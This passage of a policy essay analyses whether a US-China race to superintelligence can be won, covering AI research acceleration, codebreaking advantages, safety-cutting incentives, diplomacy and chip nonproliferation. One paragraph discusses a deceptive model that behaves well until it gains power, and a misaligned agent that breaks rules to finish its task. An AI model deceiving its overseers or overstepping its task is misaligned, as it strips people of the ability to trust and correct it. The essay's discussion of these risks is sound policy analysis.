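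Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who have a position to defend, though it published its logs and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both agents used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so a published test may soon be out of date.

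### The critics' answer

Critics think AI will make fast progress on checkable tasks, such as making existing systems more efficient, but that this will not lead to explosive progress overall. Both sides can accept most of the evidence above. They disagree about how much of building better AI needs open-ended judgment, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If frontier models improve mainly because companies optimize well-defined measures, the rejected papers matter little. If improvement depends mainly on new ideas, people may still limit its speed even when AI writes nearly all the code.

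Part of open-ended research could also become checkable. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. If such reviewers are reliable, a company could train research agents to satisfy them. But both papers in the experiments were bad, so the results can't show whether the AI reviewers recognize good research or reject everything.

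AI research may also slow because researchers crowd around the same ideas. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have since kept to one design, the transformer, for most of a decade. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. AI might make this worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. This lowers λ in the equation for research, because a million copies of one model share the same habits and so contribute much less than a million different researchers. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow AI research but sees no sign of it in the current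 pace.

Neither side has evidence that settles whether φ + λ is above 1. A single twofold or even tenfold speedup doesn't show that it is, because AI could make research faster once and then run into the next slow step. Better evidence would be a speedup that kept growing as models improved, with little help from additional chips. In a survey of the research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) finds that some systems have improved the way they produce their next improvements, but only in limited settings. Existing studies don't show self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Anthropic's figures are at least what the early part of such a process might look like. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months was gradual in the sense both sides accept, but very fast.

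### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that people cannot usefully rank intelligence on one scale. They prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful more through tools than through changes in their brains, and that AI is another tool, so it should be compared with people who use AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect few important tasks to resemble chess, where a person can hardly improve on the computer's choices. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

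The AI Futures Project replies that intelligence, like size, can be compared in some cases even if other cases are unclear. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, though it is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is. Likewise, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, even if nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein. The project also doubts that the best people are near the limit of what is possible. Political forecasting, for example, improved when Philip Tetlock identified unusually good forecasters, and again when others found better ways to combine predictions.

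A reader of the AI Futures Project's essay objected that records in fields like athletics improve by ever smaller amounts, so a series of broken records doesn't suggest unlimited growth. The objection to these examples is fair, though AI doesn't share the limits of muscles or brains.

The AI Futures Project has the better argument about the definition of superintelligence. A system that did far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task would be superintelligent even if no one could measure its intelligence with a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with people who use AI is more useful for judging whether people can keep control than for judging the race. Both countries will have people who use AI, and one country's AI may be much better.

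### Whether better methods matter before deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that AI has its effects through deployment. In the example of the two laboratories, the leader would have models five years ahead of its rival's, but it would still have to test medicines on patients, and its customers would still have to reorganize. For most of the economy, the AI Futures Project's claims about laboratories don't refute this argument.

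The argument that deployment is slow does not work for AI research itself, since a company that uses its own models to build the next ones has already deployed them in that research. The AI Futures Project also expects the resulting superintelligence to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. But this would take exceptional skill at persuasion, one of the two abilities in which Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than people. If they are right, a laboratory could have a superhuman AI researcher and still wait years for a permit to build a power plant.

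## The reply from advantages that need few adopters

Some defenders of the race framing reply that a state could gain a strategic advantage long before AI had spread through its economy, if a few agencies used it well in codebreaking, hacking, intelligence or weapons design. A codebreaking agency needs a good method, enough computers and a supply of intercepted messages, but no building permits or changes to hospitals or factories. The reply was mostly speculation until December 2026, when American officials revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use.

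### What the 2025 essay leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to answer this reply in their 2025 essay. They excluded military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, which they thought needed deeper analysis. That is reasonable for a general essay, but it limits the essay's use against Aschenbrenner, whose argument for racing is mainly military.

In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also granted that attackers can skip the slow adoption that holds back ordinary organizations. Kara Sprague, who runs the security company HackerOne, similarly argues in IT Brew that attackers gained ground in 2025 largely because they lack the obstacles to adopting AI that many defenders face. A state's hackers presumably fall in between. They have lawyers, budgets and superiors who worry about escalation, but a government can exempt a small secret unit from many of these constraints.

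### Armed forces are slow organizations too

The usual counter-argument is that armed forces are large and cautious, so AI will have to spread through them much as it spreads through an economy. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, took this view in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He disputes that there is an arms race in spending, since AI makes up only about 1% of the American defense budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the winner will be the country whose military culture makes the best use of the technology.

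Armed forces are conservative partly because they can't be sure what works until they fight a war. The cavalry, for example, was not enthusiastic about tanks. Scharre thinks that getting a new weapon first, or even having the best version of it, usually matters less than working out how to use it. He expects swarms of cooperating drones to change warfare, but over several decades. When he spoke, people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and the drones barely cooperated with one another. Armies would also have to be organized differently to use swarms. They have platoons, companies and battalions mainly because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers directly, and a swarm doesn't have that limitation.

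The 1% figure is weaker than the other evidence. One percent of the American defense budget is still several billion dollars a year, and some uses of AI are cheap. If a few specialists with a good model can find a flaw in a rival's encryption, their work may never be a noticeable share of any budget.

Ding and Allan Dafoe reached a similar conclusion in *Engines of Power* (2023), which uses the history of electricity to study how general-purpose technologies change armed forces. They argue that these technologies affect military effectiveness broadly but late, and partly by raising productivity in civilian industry. Armed forces gain most if they can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. If AI follows this pattern, a country can't get most of the military benefit from one secret laboratory.

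Ding and Dafoe contrast such technologies with the narrower inventions, such as nuclear weapons, that earlier research on military innovation had concentrated on. These can take effect much faster. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within a month of its first nuclear test. Building them had taken an enormous industrial effort, but only one specially trained air unit had to learn to use them. The American monopoly lasted four years. AI could spread through most of the armed forces as slowly as electricity did and still help a small team produce something more like the bomb, so the history of electricity doesn't rule out a sudden advantage from a single application.

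### Hacking, intelligence and cheap weapons

Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which takes place on computers and doesn't depend on moving troops and supplies. Malicious programs already copy themselves from machine to machine, but people still have to redesign them. When the Conficker worm spread across the internet, people designed each new variant that the task force fighting it faced. Scharre can imagine a future program that adapts by itself to the defenses it meets. A shortage of skilled hackers would then limit an attacker much less.

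Getting into a network is only part of gaining power from it. An agency that wanted to shut down a rival's armed forces would have to get into many separate systems, some with no connection to the internet, and keep its access secret until the day it struck. It could not rehearse the whole operation on the real target. The victim would start repairs at once, so the attacker would need conventional forces ready to exploit the confusion, and those forces adopt new technology slowly.

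Intelligence analysis needs few users but many suppliers of information. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything, so the system ran on bogus data. Better AI might catch some false reports, but its users would have trouble checking its forecasts because surprise attacks are so rare.

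Cheap weapons can also bring quick results. Ukraine, whose economy is smaller than Russia's, spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small boats packed with explosives. It used them to sink or damage several far more expensive warships and largely neutralize Russia's Black Sea fleet. Scharre thinks such weapons help smaller groups relatively more than larger ones and expects others to copy the tactic, which makes the weapons a poor basis for lasting dominance by the leading country.

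### What AI found in encryption in late 2026

Codebreaking is probably the best test of the reply, because it needs few people and depends on mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and impractical to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems. Nobody has built one yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already issued replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

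On November 30, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattices that an internal version of Claude had found, with computer-checked proofs. One presents a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

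A panel of cryptographers had seen the results two weeks before publication. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack falls far short of breaking NIST's standards. The attack would require a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It would need far more than 2^1000 operations even against the smallest versions of the two standards.

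Cryptographers still take the result seriously because of how the cost of the attack grows. Suppose there are two ways to solve a problem of size n. Method A takes 2^n steps, and method B takes n^(10 × log₂ n) steps:

| Size n | Steps with method A | Steps with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2^128 | 2^490 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^1,440 |

Method B is very poor for small problems and far better for large ones. These numbers are invented, but the new attack resembles method B, and the standards use problem sizes at which it is still much worse than other attacks. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems any easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards while developing alternatives based on different mathematics. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained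 confident in its standards and urged organizations to adopt them much faster.

The lattice findings therefore gave no state a usable advantage, and publication gave every country's cryptographers the same information. An earlier result was more damaging to its target. Anthropic reports that its Mythos model took 60 hours to improve the best-known attack on HAWK, effectively halving its key strength. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. But NIST learned of the weakness while HAWK was still a candidate for a future standard.

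Separate, still unpublished discoveries matter more for the race. On December 2, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some current encryption. The agencies said the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, sounded more alarmed in its own advice to operators of sensitive government systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes its warning that the discoveries and quantum computing together present a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

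The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said the threat would remain "the domain of national security".

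On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

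This is the best evidence so far that a lead in AI can matter to a state before the technology spreads. The discoveries came from models the public could not use, and the American government learned of them while much of the world still relied on the affected encryption. But officials have not revealed how much computing power or expertise an attacker would need, so outsiders can't tell how many secrets an intelligence agency could read.

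### How long a codebreaking advantage lasts

A codebreaking advantage over new messages ends when the target changes its encryption. Suppose countries A and B use the same vulnerable encryption and can intercept each other's messages. A finds a practical way to break it, and B finds one six months later. How much each can read then depends on how quickly the other replaces its systems:

| Time A takes to replace its systems | Time B takes | How long A can read B's new messages | How long B can read A's new messages |
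|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 4 years | 6 months |
| 4 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3.5 years |

In the second row, the country that made the discovery first ends up worse off. The example leaves out what either side does with the information, and six months of reading messages could be worth more than three years if those messages are more useful. Even so, speed of adoption matters a great deal, because everyone who uses the old encryption has to adopt the fix.

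Switching to post-quantum cryptography can take years. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important American government systems to adopt it for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole migration. Britain aims to move its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The rest probably includes many older systems that are hard to replace.

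The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore help the attacker here. A few specialists can exploit a weakness while thousands of organizations are still fixing it. Changing the encryption also doesn't protect messages that a rival has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later, so a discovery could expose years of secrets.

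Secrecy would make the advantage last longer. Britain read German Enigma messages for years during the Second World War, partly because Germany believed the cipher was secure. The American government has told everyone, including its rivals, to replace vulnerable encryption. It did so to protect its own country, which depends on much of the same encryption, even though this meant giving up part of any advantage it had. Another government might have kept the vulnerability secret.

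A discoverer also can't count on being the only one for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not revealed whether they found the same ones. They warned in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If such discoveries depend on model quality, a rival whose models are several months behind might make similar ones within months. The rival could take longer if the search needs unusual expertise or a great deal of computing.

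### Whether such an advantage could be decisive

Reading a rival's messages does not let a state impose its will on a country with nuclear weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear weapons as well. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organization RAND. Most of the contributors define AGI as a system that can do a wide range of valuable tasks at least as well as people, with some autonomy.

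Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming first strike nor a perfect defense against nuclear attack. Both are extremely complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. A rival can also use decoys, move weapons at random, keep control systems off networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies from within.

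This is a strong argument against a quick and total victory, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon on the first attempt. It is weaker for a state with a small or badly protected arsenal, and it doesn't apply to countries with no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies. A state leading in AI could also use it for espionage, sabotage and economic pressure without coming close to provoking nuclear retaliation.

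Leaders may also act on a false belief about AI. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do. If a government thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it, it might attack first, even if the rival could never have done so. Such mistakes are likely because, as Scharre points out, nobody can easily compare two countries' software without fighting, whereas a general can count enemy tanks and aircraft.

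Sarah Kreps thinks that this uncertainty is the main danger and that a faster, more transparent race could reduce it by giving states a shared understanding of what AGI can do. But speed and transparency may not go together. The December discoveries came during fast progress, and the companies withheld even their dates. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues instead that fast competition is the danger, because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners.

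Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why such uses would be hard to limit by treaty. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This might work for drones, but it would be much harder to apply to codebreaking, which an agency could do with an ordinary model in an ordinary data center.

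### Which routes to power the diffusion argument covers

Jacob Stokes wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the Washington research institute where Scharre works. Stokes examines how AGI might change the balance between the United States and China, and argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. He identifies five ways it could change a country's power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow from the others.

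The argument from slow diffusion is strongest for economic growth. RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean an early AGI lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. Slow adoption makes such a lead less likely, unless AI research accelerates enough to overcome the delay. The argument is harder to judge for influence over information. A state could run a propaganda campaign with a small staff, but whether it gains anything depends on how well AI persuades people. Loss of control is a different kind of problem because it could weaken even the country that won the race.

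Military capability covers several uses for which the argument has very different force:

| Use of AI | Who has to adopt it | How well the diffusion argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional forces | Much of the armed forces and their suppliers | Well, unless AI also speeds up manufacturing enormously |
| Intelligence analysis | A few agencies, which rely on many sources | Partly, since poor data can spoil good analysis |
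| Hacking | A small unit | Poorly for the attack itself, better for turning it into a military victory |
| Codebreaking | A small unit | Poorly, and slow replacement of old encryption prolongs the advantage |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | Specialized forces with many sensors and weapons | Partly, though Fearon's objections about testing and countermeasures matter more |

Critics of racing can use slow diffusion to argue against the claim that the first country to reach AGI will soon dominate the world economy or have a wholly new army, but not to dismiss an advantage in hacking or codebreaking, which needs few adopters. Such an advantage may last only months or a few years, but that could be long enough for a state to steal a rival's AI models or learn its plans before a war.

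## Whether competition makes countries neglect AI safety

Even a race that no country can win would be dangerous if it led the competitors to neglect safety. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as rivals deploying increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight and control. The rivals may be companies, governments or armed forces, and the danger is that reckless ones will drive out careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such races between companies are an old problem with known remedies, and that countries have little reason to start one. Their argument is about accidents, so it excludes cyberattacks and military AI.

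### How regulation ends a race between companies

Companies in many industries have competed by neglecting safety. American steamboat and mine owners did so in the 19th century, and meatpackers, clothing manufacturers and aviation companies did so around the early 20th. A factory owner who spent less on fire escapes could undercut a more careful competitor, while workers suffered most of the harm from a fire. Customers couldn't tell how safe a factory was, and workers often couldn't either, so owners gained little by being careful.

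Regulators can make carelessness expensive by setting standards and sending inspectors, making companies pay for the harm they cause, or requiring labels and certificates so that buyers know which products are safe. Once neglecting safety costs a company more than it saves, the company has no reason to compete by neglecting it.

This remedy needs an authority with power over all the competitors, and it often comes late. New York rewrote its factory safety laws after the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in 1911. A society can learn this way only if the accident is small enough for it to recover.

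### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars, where they found that safer companies did better. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded cautiously and volunteered information about its safety. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety results. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and by the time of the essay the company was due to close. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

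Waymo's driverless service has since grown, reaching 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It gave a record of about 1.5 million rides in California that month, or 357,000 a week, but nearly half of its miles carried no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla is still in the market. Its robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week, while Waymo drove seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

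Four companies are too few to prove that safety caused success, especially since Waymo also had an early start and a rich owner. Cruise is the best evidence of a link, because the loss of its permits directly took its cars off the road. If Tesla caught up with a worse safety record, the argument would look much weaker.

American regulators achieved this without heavy rules. Several federal, state and local bodies gathered evidence and set standards, and companies knew they could lose their licenses.

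### Why the remedy failed for social media

Social media companies also use AI to choose what each user sees. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on these recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies arguably gave safety too little weight, and neither customers nor regulators stopped them.

The main difference is how easily people can trace harm to a product. When a driverless car hits someone, investigators can usually find out whether the software was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager becomes depressed after years of using several apps, it is very hard to show that a particular algorithm was responsible, and researchers still disagree about how such apps affect teenagers in general. Transport regulators have also had more than a century to develop standards, and in the early decades of the automobile people did not think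 manufacturers were responsible for safety either.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence about new uses early. They concede that regulation could fail if people adopted AI faster than regulators could respond, but in 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks. The figures on doctors who consult chatbots cast doubt on that. A patient harmed because a doctor followed a chatbot's bad advice may never learn that the chatbot was involved, so this use has the same problem as social media.

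### Why countries might have less reason to race

No world regulator can revoke a country's license, so the remedy for companies doesn't work for states. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that states need it less, because a company can leave the public to suffer the harm from an accident, while a country's accidents harm its own people. If a government lets hospitals install a faulty diagnostic tool, most of the victims will be its own citizens.

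"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, which threaten other countries, but there was no equivalent race to build carelessly run power stations. Nuclear power caused a backlash in many countries because the people most at risk lived nearby, and this backlash badly hampered the industry.

Chernobyl is a problem for the analogy. The Soviet Union built the power station without the full containment structure usual in the West, although its own people lived closest to it. When a reactor exploded in 1986, fallout contaminated farmland as far away as Wales. A government can therefore accept or underestimate a serious danger to its own people, and even a power station can cause some harm in other countries.

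### When cutting safety pays

A simple example shows how much depends on where the harm falls. Suppose a government can skip a year of safety testing for an AI system. Let G be what the country gains by deploying the system earlier, H the expected harm to the whole world from skipping the tests, and s the share of that harm that falls at home. For a government that cares only about its own country, skipping the tests pays if:

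G > s × H

Say the gain is $3 billion. Without the tests, there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion.

| Share of harm at home | Expected harm at home | Net result for the country | Net result for other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | −$7 billion | 0 |
| 50% | $5 billion | −$2 billion | −$5 billion |
| 30% | $3 billion | 0 | −$7 billion |
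| 10% | $1 billion | +$2 billion | −$9 billion |

The world as a whole loses $7 billion in every case, but a selfish government will run the tests only if more than 30% of the harm would fall at home.

Suppose there are only two countries, and 90% of the harm from each country's system falls on the other. If both skip the tests, each gains $3 billion but loses $1 billion from its own system and $9 billion from its rival's. Each ends up $7 billion worse off than if both had run the tests. An agreement to test would help both, but either could gain $2 billion by breaking it. If the $3 billion came only from getting ahead of the other country, the gains would cancel out when both skipped the tests, and each would lose $10 billion.

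The race framing makes this worse because it raises G. A government that expects a year's lead to decide who dominates the world may value that lead at far more than $10 billion, and would skip the tests even if all the harm fell at home. Slow diffusion therefore matters for safety too, because if it makes a lead worth little, governments have less reason to take risks for one.

A very large danger can make a selfish government more careful even if most of the harm falls abroad. If an accident hurt every country in proportion to its economy, about a quarter of the damage would fall on the United States. With a 1% chance of an accident, the expected harm there would be $2.5 billion, so skipping the tests would just about pay. With a 10% chance, it would be $25 billion, far more than the United States would gain by skipping them. Two equally selfish governments may therefore take different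 precautions against the worst accidents because they disagree about how likely those accidents are.

### Harm that crosses borders or starts before deployment

The obvious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that advanced AI may belong near the bottom of the table because its harms can cross borders, unlike those of a faulty diagnostic tool in a local hospital. Someone who steals a model can use it anywhere, and a misaligned model could do damage in any country whose computers it can reach.

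Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned system would be trusted with important tasks, because organizations try systems on minor ones first. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would soon shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive model might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI to look for signs of deceit. That is reasonable if developers take the time to do it, but companies in a race are short of time.

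A second reply is that developers race before they release anything. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about this because they focus on deployment. But companies use unreleased models in their own research, where the models have access to valuable code and computers. The regulators of cars and hospitals don't oversee that use. Rivalry with China also limits how careful the companies are willing to be, since even Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

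### Whether rivalry has weakened AI rules

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was unclear whether arms-race rhetoric had slowed regulation in either the United States or China. American state legislatures had considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Most high-risk industries also had safety rules that applied whether or not a company used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign that governments were accepting accidents at home to help their AI industries win.

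In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order's stated reason was that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. Trump was still arguing for unfettered development to keep the American edge at his September 2026 summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times also reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

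The United States has not given up on safety rules. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and in September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Most of the dispute is about rules for developing models, and some rules for using them remain in place. Utah still requires doctors to check AI prescriptions, and Waymo still needs permits. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower point, that governments have not rushed to deploy AI carelessly, has held up better than their doubt that rivalry affects regulation.

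It is also hard to tell how much of Trump's opposition to guardrails comes from fear of China. Many politicians and companies would oppose regulation anyway, and rivalry gives them a good argument. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how such arguments can sustain themselves. It compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained on Nvidia chips with reduced specifications. American officials treated the model's success as a reason for tighter export controls, while Chinese state media treated it as proof that the controls had failed and that China should become self-sufficient. Each government's response then gave the other new evidence of a race. The study doesn't measure safety rules, but it helps explain how officials' estimates of G could rise without new evidence of what a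 lead is worth.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the European Union's AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning apps that use AI to make fake nude images. Legislators may have wanted the delay to help European companies compete, but those companies compete with American firms at least as much as with Chinese ones. The delay is therefore weak evidence about the effects of rivalry with China.

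China has kept adding AI rules, such as a requirement since September 2025 that companies label AI-generated content. At the September summit, Xi was more open to limits than Trump and said AI should always remain under human control. That statement committed him to little, and China's rules also serve its system of censorship. Still, the Chinese government evidently doesn't think it has to abandon regulation to compete.

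### What the US-China talks produced

The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI risks while each suspected the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

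After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major military operations. The narrower version would still allow many uses of autonomous drones. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

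The talks did not slow the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

In the payoff example, an incident channel could reduce H, because a country that gets an early warning can limit the damage. It could also keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But it doesn't make either country compensate others for the harm it causes abroad, and none of the announced agreements requires a government to delay an unsafe model. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange testing methods, which could make testing cheaper and so reduce the gain from skipping it. Trump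 and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

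## Why critics reject nonproliferation and what its defenders answer

A government can use nonproliferation to try to keep powerful AI from anyone it doubts will handle it carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't work for long and would leave society more fragile when it failed. Defenders reply that even imperfect restrictions gain time. The two sides therefore disagree about how many months restrictions would gain and whether anyone could make good use of them.

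### Sabotage for great powers, denial for terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make one of the most detailed cases for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want different policies for great powers and for "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that rivals can deter a great power because it has a lot to lose, but that terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to deny them the means to do harm.

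Hendrycks and his co-authors call their form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of it, a rival would sabotage the project. The rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and finally with missiles. They think this deterrence already exists because large data centers are so hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still compromise it.

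Nonproliferation supports deterrence by keeping large numbers of chips away from governments that might ignore the threat. Governments would control three things:

| What they control | How |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Licences for every sale and resale, inspections, and chips that report their location and shut down if someone moves them without permission |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) and research secrets | Staff vetting, tighter access inside companies, and an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists |
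| Use of models that companies host | Training models to refuse dangerous requests, filters, and checks on customers' identity |

Aschenbrenner wanted nonproliferation to preserve an American lead, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want it mainly to stop terrorists. They don't try to make American laboratories secure against China, which they consider implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. An objection to one version may not apply to the other.

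*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence a promising alternative to racing but warns that it could lead to war. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, so better protection against theft could make a crisis between great powers more dangerous. A government might also mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce that risk, perhaps with AI inspectors that report only whether a project breaks the rules.

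### Whether chips are like enriched uranium

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that the knowledge needed to build leading AI models is already widespread. Many organizations publish their complete code, data and training methods, and a government or rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. Keeping such models scarce would therefore take unprecedented international cooperation.

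In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation needed a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because bomb makers depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips are one, and want governments to treat them like enriched uranium. They point out that few companies can make these chips and that the computing power used to train a model correlates more than 95% with its benchmark performance.

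Defenders are right that governments can make it harder to train a leading model, since training takes a huge number of chips, but critics are right that restricting chips does much less to stop a trained model from spreading. A country needs more uranium for each new bomb, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of all the computing that went into them, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Chip controls are therefore much better at slowing a rival's laboratories than at keeping a published model from terrorists.

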